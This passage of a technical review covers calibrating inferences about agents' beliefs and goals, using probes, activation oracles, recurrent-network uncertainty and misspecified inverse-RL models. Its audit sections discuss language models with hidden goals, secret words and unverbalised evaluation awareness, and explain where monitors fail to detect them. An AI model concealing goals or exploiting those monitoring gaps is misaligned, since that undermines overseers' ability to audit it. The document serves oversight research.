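| 0 | 16 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 6.4 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 43% |

When an agent's answers are correlated, asking more questions makes an interval that assumes independence more overconfident. With a pairwise correlation of 0.5, even a thousand answers give no more information than two independent ones, but the reported interval keeps shrinking as answers are added.

In Smolin and Wilder's main data, the model reasoned separately for each answer, so the answers didn't share a line of reasoning. They could still share errors due to wording. The parameters $\alpha_j$ account for a general reluctance to bet, but not for a reluctance specific to one patient that affects all four bets about them. Adding a second latent number didn't improve predictions, which suggests that such effects are small. But a correlation of only 0.1 would cut coverage to 70% and might be too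 weak to show up in the predictions.

In a separate experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder sampled five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain and asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in answers to the same case.

If an observer treats answers that follow the same reasoning as independent, the resulting interval can be too narrow for the model's average belief across conversations and too wide for its belief in the conversation that produced the answers. Suppose the observer collects five such answers and computes a 90% interval, giving each answer the full variance seen across conversations. If half of that variance comes from the reasoning, the interval covers the average belief only 66% of the time, but it covers the belief in that conversation 98% of the time.

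### What the evidence supports and what the agent believes

In some tasks, a simulator can calculate what an ideal agent would believe. Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, used such tasks in November 2026 to train models that process images and text. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. If the agent lifts cups 1 and 3 and finds no red cylinder, it must be under cup 2 or cup 4, with a probability of one half each. In general, if $h$ is the hidden answer, $p_0$ is the prior and $o_k$ is what the agent sees after action $k$, the exact posterior after $t$ actions is

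$$p_t(h) \propto p_0(h) \prod_{k \le t} p(o_k \mid h, a_{1:k})$$

The simulator can calculate this because it knows the possible answers and what each action would reveal under each of them.

The exact posterior describes what the evidence supports, which may differ from what the agent believes. Before each action, the agents in the study wrote a line listing the answers they still considered possible. Before the new training, that line matched the answers the evidence still allowed on 47 to 48% of turns in a set of games called HiddenGames, and on 76 to 82% of turns in a set of visual puzzles called Pro-Worlds. An observer who treated the exact posterior as the agent's belief would therefore have contradicted the agent's own statement on about half the turns in HiddenGames.

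The agents' actions often didn't match their statements either. When the evidence was insufficient and the agent's own statement still listed several possible answers, the untrained models gave a final answer on 3 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the task. Sin and colleagues then rewarded actions that made sense under the exact posterior, which cut this rate to between 0.1 and 2.2%. The statements did not become consistently more accurate, and many of those that gave a single answer were still wrong. The training mainly taught the agents to keep looking when their statements still listed more than one answer.

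An observer who infers an agent's beliefs from its actions can become overconfident by underestimating how often agents act while unsure. Suppose the observer initially thinks an agent is equally likely to have settled on one answer or to still consider several possible. The observer assumes that agents answer on 90% of turns when they have settled and 2% when they are unsure. When the agent answers, the observer becomes 98% sure that it has settled. If unsure agents actually answer on 68% of turns, the correct probability is only 57%.

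The written line is an imperfect measure of belief because it lists possible answers without probabilities, and the agent may not act on it. A better test of an observer's calibration would use a program that acts on the exact posterior, like the one Sin and colleagues use to score actions. The observer could infer the program's belief from its actions and compare that estimate with the simulator's calculation.

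### Uncertainty in a recurrent network

Many agents don't state their beliefs. A recurrent network summarises what it has seen in a list of numbers called its hidden state, which gives a single estimate of the situation with no measure of uncertainty. *Bayesian Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Laplace Variational Recurrent Networks* (de Vries, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the Laplace approximation to add this measure for agents that are trained on many related tasks and have to work out which one they are facing.

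Their method places a normal distribution around the hidden state $\phi_t$. In its simplest form, the precision matrix is

$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{i<t} J_i J_i^\top$$

where $J_i$ measures how much the network's next hidden state would change if its current one changed slightly, given observation $i$. This requires no retraining. The distribution is meant to describe the agent's uncertainty about its task, not the observer's uncertainty about the agent.

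As an agent learns which task it faces, the entropy of its belief should fall and successive beliefs should become more alike. When de Vries and colleagues applied one version of their method to ordinary trained networks, the entropy fell but the KL divergence between successive distributions grew. They conclude that the networks become more confident without settling on an answer.

The falling entropy is weak evidence for this, because that version adds non-negative precision at each step, so entropy cannot rise. The growing divergence is more informative, but it also depends on the width of the distributions. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and means a distance $d$ apart, the divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$. If the hidden state keeps moving by 0.5 per step while $\sigma$ shrinks from 1 to 0.1, the divergence rises from 0.125 to 12.5. The hidden state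 could also keep moving for reasons unrelated to the agent's belief about its task, such as tracking the agent's position.

Other versions of the method gave different results. One version's uncertainty stayed roughly constant in the reinforcement-learning tests. The same version made predictions much worse on a curve-fitting task, and the researchers think its distribution may have been too wide. They acknowledge that their assumptions don't fully match how the networks work, and that the method can reveal overconfidence but not correct it.

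A comparison with an exact posterior would be a stronger test. One of the tasks was a grid of 25 squares with a hidden goal, where the exact belief is easy to calculate. If the agent has visited ten squares without finding the goal, each of the other 15 has a 1/15 probability of containing it. Before making the comparison, the observer would have to work out which squares each hidden state favours.

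### Several beliefs at once

An agent usually has many beliefs, and they may depend on each other. Chen, Cova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning*, inferred six beliefs of people caught up in wildfires, such as "my home will be damaged" and "I might be injured". They trained their model to predict what people did, without telling it what they believed. Its prior links the beliefs in pairs, but the approximate posterior used in training treats them as independent:

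$$q(b_t \mid o_t, a_t) = \prod_{i=1}^{6} q(b_{t,i} \mid o_t, a_t)$$

This mean-field approximation tends to make intervals too narrow for quantities such as reward weights, but for yes-or-no beliefs it can change the probability itself. Suppose the exact posterior gives a 45% chance that a person expects both their home and their neighbourhood to burn, a 45% chance that they expect neither, and a 5% chance for each of the other two combinations. Each belief then has a probability of 50%. Among distributions that treat the two beliefs as independent, two tie for the lowest KL divergence. One gives each belief a probability of 75% and the other gives each 25%, and the algorithm's starting point can determine which one it returns.

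Chen and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened in their model. In normal use, the model drops the independent posterior and adds up the probabilities of all 64 combinations of beliefs. The researchers also tried mean-field and MCMC approximations at this stage. The three methods predicted people's immediate reactions with 82 to 84% accuracy and their final decisions with about 92%. The methods could still have produced different probabilities, because a prediction stays the same whether its probability is 60% or 95%.

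In the main setup, rank correlations between the inferred beliefs and people's own survey ratings ranged from 0.18 to 0.41. These correlations measure how well the model ranks people but don't show whether it is overconfident.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a model can predict people's actions accurately and still infer beliefs that conflict with what they report. Their model includes a term that ties each belief to the meaning of its description. When they removed it, the correlations with the survey ratings became negative for all six beliefs. For example, the model tended to infer less fear in people who reported more. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 86% on final decisions but rose from 84% to 87% on immediate reactions.

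## Confidence in what is read from a model's activations

An observer with access to an agent's network can examine its internal computations instead of relying on what it does or writes. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The observer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read one property from these numbers, or pass them to a second language model, called an activation oracle, and ask it a question. Both methods can attach a number between 0 and 1 to an answer, but that number isn't necessarily the probability that the answer is right.

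### What a probe's output means

A simple probe averages the activations over a text into one vector $x$ and converts a weighted sum of its entries into a number between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

To train it, the observer needs examples with a label $y$, which is 1 if the example has the property and 0 if not. Training looks for the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise the average of

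$$-\bigl[\,y\log p+(1-y)\log(1-p)\,\bigr]$$

If 70% of the examples with similar activations have the property, the loss on those examples is lowest at $p = 0.7$, so training pushes the output towards that frequency.

The probabilities from a well-calibrated probe match the frequencies in its training examples. The mix of those examples therefore acts as the prior, even if nobody chose it for that purpose. Suppose half of the models in the training set hide a goal, and the probe gives a 90% probability that a new model does, which is odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 100 of the models that the observer audits hides a goal, the correct odds are $9 \times 1/99$, or 1 to 11, and the probability is about 8%.

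### Probes compared with a model's own confidence

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied a language model trained to forecast news events. The model reads a question and some news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers trained probes on tens of thousands of graded forecasts to predict whether an answer would be correct, then tested them on 302 new questions with ten answers each.

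The model was overconfident. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time. The probe's expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was less than half that of the model's stated confidence. The researchers also tested the forecaster on questions from two new sources and trained probes for two general-purpose models.

| Model and questions | ECE of the probe | ECE of stated confidence |
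|---|---|---|
| Forecaster, familiar kind of question | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Forecaster, sports news | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Forecaster, Al Jazeera news | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasting | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasting | 0.102 | 0.255 |

The probe was better calibrated than the stated number in every row, but its calibration was worse on new data. Its error was more than three times as large on the Al Jazeera questions as on the familiar ones.

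The 0.044 may also make the probe look slightly better than it is, because the researchers seem to have chosen its layer and design using results on the same test questions. The choice of design matters because probes that learn which tokens to weight most were persistently overconfident, although they had the same training objective as the chosen design and separated right from wrong answers about as well. For the two GLM models, the researchers made these choices on separate questions, and the probes' advantage was even larger.

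The comparison also favours the probe because only the probe was trained on graded forecasts. On the familiar questions, the probe and the stated number ranked answers equally well. Both had an AUROC (the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than an incorrect one) of 0.76. Rescaling the stated number with the same grades might therefore have closed much of the gap. A test on new mathematics competitions supports this. For a model trained to state calibrated confidence, the rescaled stated number had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143), though the probe ranked answers better.

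In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) found probes less useful. They put 500 trivia questions to seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters and tried to predict which answers were correct. Their simplest measure of confidence was the probability a model gave the tokens of its own answer, adjusted for length. In the five models with at least 410 million parameters, this measure beat the best probe by 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, where the measure scored 0.76 and the probe 0.66. In the two smallest models, the probe did slightly better.

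These results concern ranking only, on a single set of trivia questions, so they don't show which method is better calibrated or how either would do on new kinds of data. They also conflict with one of Sarfati and colleagues' results, in which a probe on an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.89 on the mathematics competitions, compared with 0.75 for token probabilities. One likely reason is that the mathematics probe was trained on about 4,000 questions and Roy and colleagues' probes on a few hundred. Another is that the mathematics probe read the activations after the model had finished reasoning, while the trivia probes read them at the start of the answer.

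All these probes predict whether an answer is correct, which is related to what the model believes but not the same. When Sarfati and colleagues removed or inserted news articles, the output of a similar probe moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 84% of cases.

### Asking another language model

A probe needs labelled examples of every property the observer wants to read. An activation oracle can take a question about a property for which nobody has labelled any examples. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from a copy of the target, the model under inspection, with a small set of additional weights. The oracle's prompt contains placeholder tokens followed by a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?" At each placeholder, the oracle has an activation $h$ of its own. An early layer adds the target's activation $v$, rescaled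 to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds: questions about the target's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the tokens before or after the activations.

An oracle gives a probability to every token it could write next. On material like its training examples, a token's probability should be close to how often that token is correct, for the same reason as with a probe. But auditors want to use oracles on models with hidden goals, and the training data contained no activations from models that had learned a secret. For those models, the probability that the oracle will write a word may be far from the probability that the word is right. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't train the oracles to express uncertainty, and that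 the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low.

An oracle's bias towards certain words can hide what it has detected. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that some oracles answer "No" to most yes-or-no questions. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was biased towards pleasing the user, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" had an AUROC of 0.83, which shows that the oracle had detected the relevant information but its threshold for answering "Yes" was in the wrong place.

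### Twenty secret words

Torrielli and colleagues compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using a game in which every answer is clearly right or wrong. The target was a language model trained to give hints about a secret word without writing it. Each of 20 secret words, such as "moon" and "chair", had its own copy of the target. The researchers gave each copy 100 prompts, such as "Hint me", recorded its activations on the last ten tokens, and asked the oracle three versions of the question. This gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Without the activations, the oracle's input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most one time in twenty.

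The five methods work as follows:

- **Answer probability:** The oracle writes its most likely answer. The confidence is the probability it gave to the tokens of the answer word.
- **Agreement:** The oracle answers twenty times with some randomness. The most common word is the answer, and its share of the twenty is the confidence.
- **Stated number:** The oracle answers, then rates its confidence from 0 to 100.
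- **Scored labels:** The oracle answers, and the researchers compute how likely it is to describe its confidence with each of five labels from "very low" to "very high". The confidence is the probability of "very high".
- **Scored candidates:** The researchers compute the probability of each of the 20 words as the answer and divide by their total. The word with the highest share is the answer, and its share is the confidence.

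The free-text answers were correct 41% of the time on Qwen3-8B, 23% on Qwen3.6-27B, 22% on Gemma-2-9B and 43% on Gemma-3-27B. With scored candidates, accuracy rose to 65%, 53%, 59% and 55%, respectively. The table gives the ECE, then the AUROC.

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.255, 0.840 | 0.131, 0.835 | 0.037, 0.666 | 0.151, 0.905 |
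| Agreement, standard randomness | 0.057, 0.829 | 0.147, 0.851 | 0.177, 0.724 | 0.134, 0.887 |
| Stated number | 0.582, 0.516 | 0.753, 0.404 | 0.783, 0.500 | 0.562, 0.531 |
| Scored labels | 0.425, 0.812 | 0.069, 0.778 | 0.181, 0.635 | 0.088, 0.813 |
| Scored candidates | 0.078, 0.940 | 0.080, 0.936 | 0.090, 0.922 | 0.131, 0.959 |

Scored candidates had the best AUROC on every oracle. The most confident half of their answers was at least 90% accurate.

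Agreement was the most reliable method for free text because its worst ECE was 0.177, compared with 0.255 for answer probability and 0.425 for scored labels. Scored labels were better calibrated on both 27-billion-parameter models, but an auditor who didn't know the secret words couldn't have predicted that.

The lowest ECE in the table, 0.037, is misleading. On Gemma-2-9B, answer probability had a Brier score (mean squared error) of 0.162, only slightly better than the 0.170 from giving every answer a confidence of 22%. On Qwen3-8B, the same method ranked answers well but was so underconfident that its Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.243 from a constant confidence.

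The confidence numbers the oracles stated were not a useful guide to their accuracy. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time but was wrong 78% of the time, which gave it an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.783. On Qwen3.6-27B, the stated numbers were higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones. The scored labels show that the oracles contain some information about their own accuracy. "Very high" was the most likely label in nearly every case, but its probability tended to be higher when the answer was right.

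*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found a similar split in ordinary models rating their own answers. The direction in a model's activations that best predicts its accuracy was almost at right angles to the direction that best predicts its stated confidence. Their cosine similarity was below 0.04, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction.

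The 6,000 samples are less evidence than they seem, because they cover only 20 words and some words are much easier than others. On Qwen3-8B, agreement found "moon" 83% of the time and "rock" 12%. Keeping only two fairly easy words, "snow" and "ship", raised the ECE of agreement on this oracle from 0.057 to 0.213. The AUROC ranking of the methods is more secure, since it stayed the same in nearly every random resample of the words.

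### Why a list of candidates helps

In free text, the oracle can write any word, not just a candidate for the secret word. Suppose it gives 60% to "secret" and 20% to "password", which aren't candidates, and 15% to "moon", 3% to "snow" and 2% to the other 18 candidates together. It will usually write "secret", which repeats a word from the question. If the researchers score only the candidates, which total 20%, "moon" gets $15/20$, or 75%, and "snow" gets 15%.

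In the experiment, 98 to 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and the candidate scores identified the secret word in 32 to 48% of those cases. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, the candidate scores identified it about a quarter of the time.

### How randomness sets the confidence

The agreement method depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. At temperature $T$, the oracle samples each token with probability proportional to $p^{1/T}$, where $p$ is its probability at $T=1$. If "moon" has probability 60% and "snow" 40% at $T=1$, the oracle samples "moon" 79% of the time at $T=0.3$ and 55% of the time at $T=2$. The auditor can therefore make the oracle look more or less certain by changing the temperature, even though the evidence stays the same.

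On Gemma-2-9B, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.75 reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.613 to 0.040, while accuracy stayed between 20 and 22%. The best temperature was 1.0 on Qwen3-8B, 1.3 on Gemma-3-27B, 1.75 on Gemma-2-9B and 2.0 on Qwen3.6-27B. Torrielli and colleagues suggest choosing the temperature at which average agreement equals accuracy on a few known words. On Gemma-3-27B, doing this with five known words reduced the ECE from 0.135 to 0.124, close to the best possible 0.117.

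The number of samples also affects calibration. With three samples, the most common answer always makes up at least a third of the total, however uncertain the oracle is. On Gemma-2-9B, using three samples gave an ECE of 0.31, compared with 0.05 for twenty samples at the same temperature.

Corrections learned on some words don't always work on others. Torrielli and colleagues used ten of the words to fit a curve that converts agreement into a probability, then tested it on the other ten. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.145 to 0.012 on Qwen3.6-27B but rose from 0.061 to 0.094 on Qwen3-8B.

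An auditor who needs only a few reliable answers can instead discard those with low agreement. Bauer and colleagues kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed. Accuracy rose from 47% to 94%, but only 19% of the answers remained, so the filter discarded roughly three-fifths of the correct ones.

### When the goal is not on the list

An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates and no labelled examples. For this case, Torrielli and colleagues recommend using answer probability or agreement to decide which answers to check by hand first. Their AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.91 for these methods support the recommendation, but may overstate how well the methods would work for such an auditor, because the researchers used information that the auditor lacks. They extracted each answer by searching the oracle's text for one of the 20 words, and for three of the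 four oracles they chose which layer to read by checking which gave the most correct answers.

Real goals also take more than one word to describe, which makes agreement between answers harder to interpret. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) asked oracles about models that were reasoning through mathematics, physics and logic problems. Another language model judged 49% of the answers to be vague or generic. Twenty answers that all amount to "the model is solving a problem" would agree perfectly and probably be true, but an auditor would learn nothing from them.

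Twenty samples from one oracle can also share a mistake. Jakkli and colleagues found 54 short passages that a model had written both when its problem was complete and when the problem lacked important information. For 53 of them, the oracle gave the same verdict in both cases, which suggests that it relied on the words rather than on the model's state. High agreement between samples would then show only that the oracle interprets the same words consistently.

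The auditor could write a list of possible goals and score those. But the scores then have to add up to 100% even if the true goal isn't on the list. If $q$ is a correct probability for a goal on the assumption that the list is complete, and $m$ is the probability that the true goal is missing from it, the actual probability is

$$(1-m)\,q$$

If there is a 30% chance ($m = 0.3$) that the true goal is missing from the list of candidates, a goal that scores 90% has a 0.7 × 0.9 = 63% probability of being the true one. To update $m$ on the activations, the auditor would need to know how likely those activations are under goals that nobody has thought of.

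The probability that the oracle gives to words outside the list isn't a good estimate of $m$ either. In the secret-word test, the true word was always on the list, so $m$ was zero, yet the oracles often gave higher probability to words that weren't on it. The scored candidates were well calibrated, but this was also measured with the true word always on the list. If the true word were missing for 30% of the Qwen3-8B targets and the confidences stayed the same, accuracy would fall from 65% to 45%, and the ECE would rise from 0.078 to at least 0.11. In practice the confidences might fall too, which researchers could test by deleting the true word from the list and scoring the rest.

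Building the list from the oracle's own free-text answers would help only if the true goal appeared among them. In 44 to 64% of the secret-word samples, none of the twenty answers contained the word. Even a complete list doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) found that neither probes nor activation oracles could reliably detect whether a model had recognised that it was being tested, even though that question has only two possible answers.

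## When the assumed model of the agent is wrong

A posterior over goals depends on an assumed model of how the agent chooses, usually the Boltzmann-rational model with a fixed discount factor. The model is misspecified if it doesn't match the process that produced the behaviour. Misspecification can make an observer certain of a goal the agent doesn't have, even if the observer computes the exact posterior and has unlimited data.

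### Certain of the wrong number

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two one-way corridors. One leads to a coin worth 4 in one step, and the other to a gem worth 10 in three steps. The agent is short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.5, so it values the gem corridor at $10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5$. With a rationality coefficient of 1, the agent chooses the coin 82% of the time.

The observer knows what the coin is worth and wants to infer the gem's worth, $G$, but assumes a discount factor of 0.9. The choices then fit best if $0.9^2\,G = 2.5$, which makes $G$ about 3.1, although its true value is 10. With a flat prior, the observer's 90% interval runs from about 2.6 to 3.6 after 100 choices, and from about 3.03 to 3.14 after 10,000.

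In general, as the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the candidate whose predictions have the lowest KL divergence from the real behaviour:

$$\theta^\dagger = \arg\min_\theta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{true}}(\text{behaviour})\,\|\,p(\text{behaviour} \mid \theta)\bigr)$$

*Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) credits Berk with the first analysis, in 1966, of inference when the assumed model is wrong. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a similar result for inferred rewards. Its error bound has one term that shrinks with more data and another, due to misspecification, that doesn't.

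Some statisticians call a credible set well calibrated if it contains the best-fitting value at the stated rate, whether or not that value is correct. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) uses this definition. The observer of the corridors meets it, because the 90% intervals contain 3.1 about 90% of the time, but with enough data they never contain 10. Intervals can also have the wrong width. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) notes that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level even when the posterior centres on the right value.

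Simulation-based calibration checking misses the error because it draws its test cases from the assumed model. The observer would simulate agents with a discount factor of 0.9, recover their gem values correctly and get a flat histogram. Simulating agents with a discount factor of 0.5 would expose the problem, but only an observer who already suspected short-sightedness would think to try this.

### Short-sighted demonstrators

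Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how much damage such errors do. They simulated people with biases such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness by altering the equation that a planner uses to compute values. Their main test used 20 random environments, each with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. They computed exact posteriors from up to 30 recorded steps, so approximation errors did not affect the results. They scored each posterior by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer who gave all 64 reward functions equal probability would score $\log 64 \approx 4.16$.

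When the observer knew the bias, biased behaviour was often more informative than rational behaviour. In a driving simulator with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved similarly under all four. The observer's log loss was 1.383, almost exactly the $\log 4$ of an observer who learned nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they valued speed enough, and otherwise merged between two cars. For these drivers, the observer's log loss was 0.690, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the true reward function, compared with 25% for an observer who learned nothing.

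When the observer assumed Boltzmann-rational choice instead, its posteriors were sometimes worse than the prior. A calibrated observer can't do worse than a correct prior on average log loss, so these posteriors must have been confidently wrong. In one gridworld, a short-sighted agent went to the nearer of two rewards because the farther one was beyond its planning horizon. The observer concluded that the nearer reward couldn't be much smaller than the farther one.

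In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong degree still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. This was true even of an observer who confused a fixed planning horizon with a low discount factor.

### Options the agent never had

The Boltzmann-rational model compares the chosen action with every action the agent could have taken, so the observer also needs the right list of options. Suppose an agent that avoids lava must choose between a path with three lava squares and a path with four, and takes the first. The observer mistakenly thinks the options were paths with three, one and no lava squares, and initially considers it equally likely that each lava square adds 1 to the agent's reward or subtracts 1. After seeing the choice, the observer wrongly infers that the agent probably seeks lava.

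With a rationality coefficient of 1, an agent that likes lava would choose the three-square path from the observer's list 84% of the time, and one that avoids lava would choose it 3.5% of the time, so the observer becomes 96% sure that the agent likes lava. With the correct list, the observer would be 73% sure that the agent avoids lava. Each further choice of the same path multiplies the mistaken observer's odds that the agent likes lava by 24.

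In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) tested such errors in four 400-square gridworlds. A simulated person picked the best demonstration from one list, while a robot assumed the person had chosen from another. For each kind of error, the researchers compared the robot's posterior in 24 cases with the one it would have had with the correct list.

When the list the robot assumed left out some of the person's options but included the best one, the robot's posterior was too narrow, with entropy 0.256 lower on average. The reverse mistake made the posterior too wide by the same amount, because swapping the two lists turns one error into the other.

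The most harmful error occurred when the robot's list included the best option, which the person didn't have, and the person had options the robot didn't know about. The robot's average loss in return was 2.06, compared with 0.23 or less for the two most similar kinds of error. Only in this case can the person's choice be the worst on the robot's list, as in the lava example, so that the robot updates towards the opposite goal. This was rare. The median loss was zero, and a single case with a loss of 24.7 accounted for half of the total.

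Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few. In the lava example, this helps only a little. If the observer adds the four-square path to the list, the probability that the agent likes lava falls from 96% to 88%.

### From simulated people to trained agents

These demonstrators stand in for people, but the same calculation applies to neural networks. A network trained with a low discount factor can behave like a short-sighted planner. If a network never discovered an action in training, it may not take that action even when doing so would serve its goal. An observer who assumes the action was an option will then treat the network's failure to take it as evidence about its goal.

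The specific human biases are less relevant to trained agents. Training on a numerical reward has no obvious tendency to produce loss aversion, for example. It also helps that observers often know the training discount factor and the full list of actions, and can put copies of the agent in any situation they like. But the training settings don't determine how a network behaves in unfamiliar situations.

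### How much harm a small error can do

The errors above were large. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a nearly correct model of the agent leads to a nearly correct estimate of its reward. They studied the single best-fitting estimate, where a posterior concentrates with enough data, so their results concern the posterior's location, not its width.

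Their first result is negative. For any recorded set of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they construct an agent that is as close as one likes to the assumed model in every state, but whose true reward parameters are far from the inferred ones. (They put the squared error at more than half the largest squared distance between two candidates. It should be a quarter, because an estimate in the middle of a one-dimensional range is never more than half the range from the truth.)

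The construction changes the agent's behaviour only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. Suppose the assumed model spreads actions evenly between 0 and 1, and the real agent is a thousand times as likely as the model predicts to act within an interval one millionth wide. The KL divergence is only 0.006, yet an observer using the assumed model completely misreads a recorded action in that interval. The real agent acts there only 0.1% of the time, and Hong and colleagues consider the construction unlikely to arise in practice.

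Their second result is a bound. If $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter and $\theta^*$ the true one, then on average

$$\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\pi^*$ gives the agent's real action probabilities, $\tilde\pi$ gives the assumed ones, and the average is over the states that the agent visits. The bound requires a single best-fitting parameter and strong log-concavity, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least $c$ as the parameter changes. With unlimited data, the reason is simple. The true parameter fits the behaviour worse than the best-fitting one by at most the KL divergence, and the fit gets worse at least quadratically with distance, so the two can't be far apart.

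Log-concavity fails if an action is best for low and high values of the parameter but not for values in between. Hong and colleagues give an example in a grid of nine squares. The bound is also of little use when $c$ is small. In the corridor example, with gem values between 0 and 10, $c$ is at most about 0.01 and the bound exceeds 500, although the squared error cannot exceed 100.

In the experiments, the inferred parameter became more accurate as the assumed model more closely matched the real agent. The agents included gridworld planners that underestimated how often they would slip, neural networks that had trained too briefly to land a simulated spacecraft, and an agent that imitated the play of ten people. These results are encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, which leaves little room for ambiguity.

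*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) reaches more pessimistic conclusions by allowing every possible reward function. It proves that an observer who assumes Boltzmann-rational choice can have the wrong rationality coefficient and still infer a reward that ranks all policies correctly. No other error is harmless by that standard. If the inferred reward only needs to have the same best policies as the true one, the observer can also be wrong about how the agent chooses, as long as the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often. A wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment can still lead to a reward with different best policies.

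Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, examine arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the agent. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (same ranking of policies) to 1 (opposite ranking). For almost all pairs, the distance is close to 0.5. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward function cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one.

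The paper's explanation uses potential shaping. Suppose an agent can leave a building directly or through a side room. The reward for entering the room is then raised by $0.9x$, and the reward for leaving it is lowered by $x$. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.9, these changes cancel. With a discount factor of 0.89, the route through the room gains $0.9x - 0.89x = 0.01x$. If $x$ is 1,000, the gain is 10, which can reverse the agent's preference. An observer who assumes 0.9 can't distinguish the two reward functions, although they can lead the real agent to act differently.

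Skalse and Abate also criticise the assumption that there is a single best fit, which potential shaping violates. They object to the use of squared distance as well, because a very small reward and its negative are close by that measure but rank all policies in opposite orders.

Both sets of results can be true because they allow different reward functions. The reversal above requires rewards of around 1,000 that almost cancel. If $x$ is 10, the gain is only 0.1. A prior that makes huge cancelling rewards unlikely therefore limits the harm from a small error in the discount factor. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the reward functions might avoid some of their negative results. But the restriction must not exclude the true reward, and it doesn't help much with large errors. For example, with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, an $x$ of 10 changes the value by 4.

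The rationality coefficient matters more for calibration than these theorems suggest. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong value only rescales the inferred reward. But if the candidate goals have fixed rewards, a wrong value can make the observer overconfident, as with the five identical actions.

### Inferring the agent's limits as well

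One remedy is to infer the agent's limitations together with its goal. In the corridor example, the observer could put a prior on the discount factor $\gamma$. The choices determine only $\gamma^2 G = 2.5$, so a discount factor of 0.5 with a gem worth 10 fits as well as 0.9 with a gem worth 3.1. The posterior for $G$ becomes much wider but no longer excludes the true value.

A second pair of corridors can separate the two explanations. If the gem is two steps away instead of three, the agent takes it 73% of the time, which implies $\gamma G = 5$. Dividing 2.5 by 5 gives $\gamma = 0.5$, so $G = 10$. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes how to choose environments that reveal an agent's planning limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) instead uses several experts with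 the same reward function but different discount factors.

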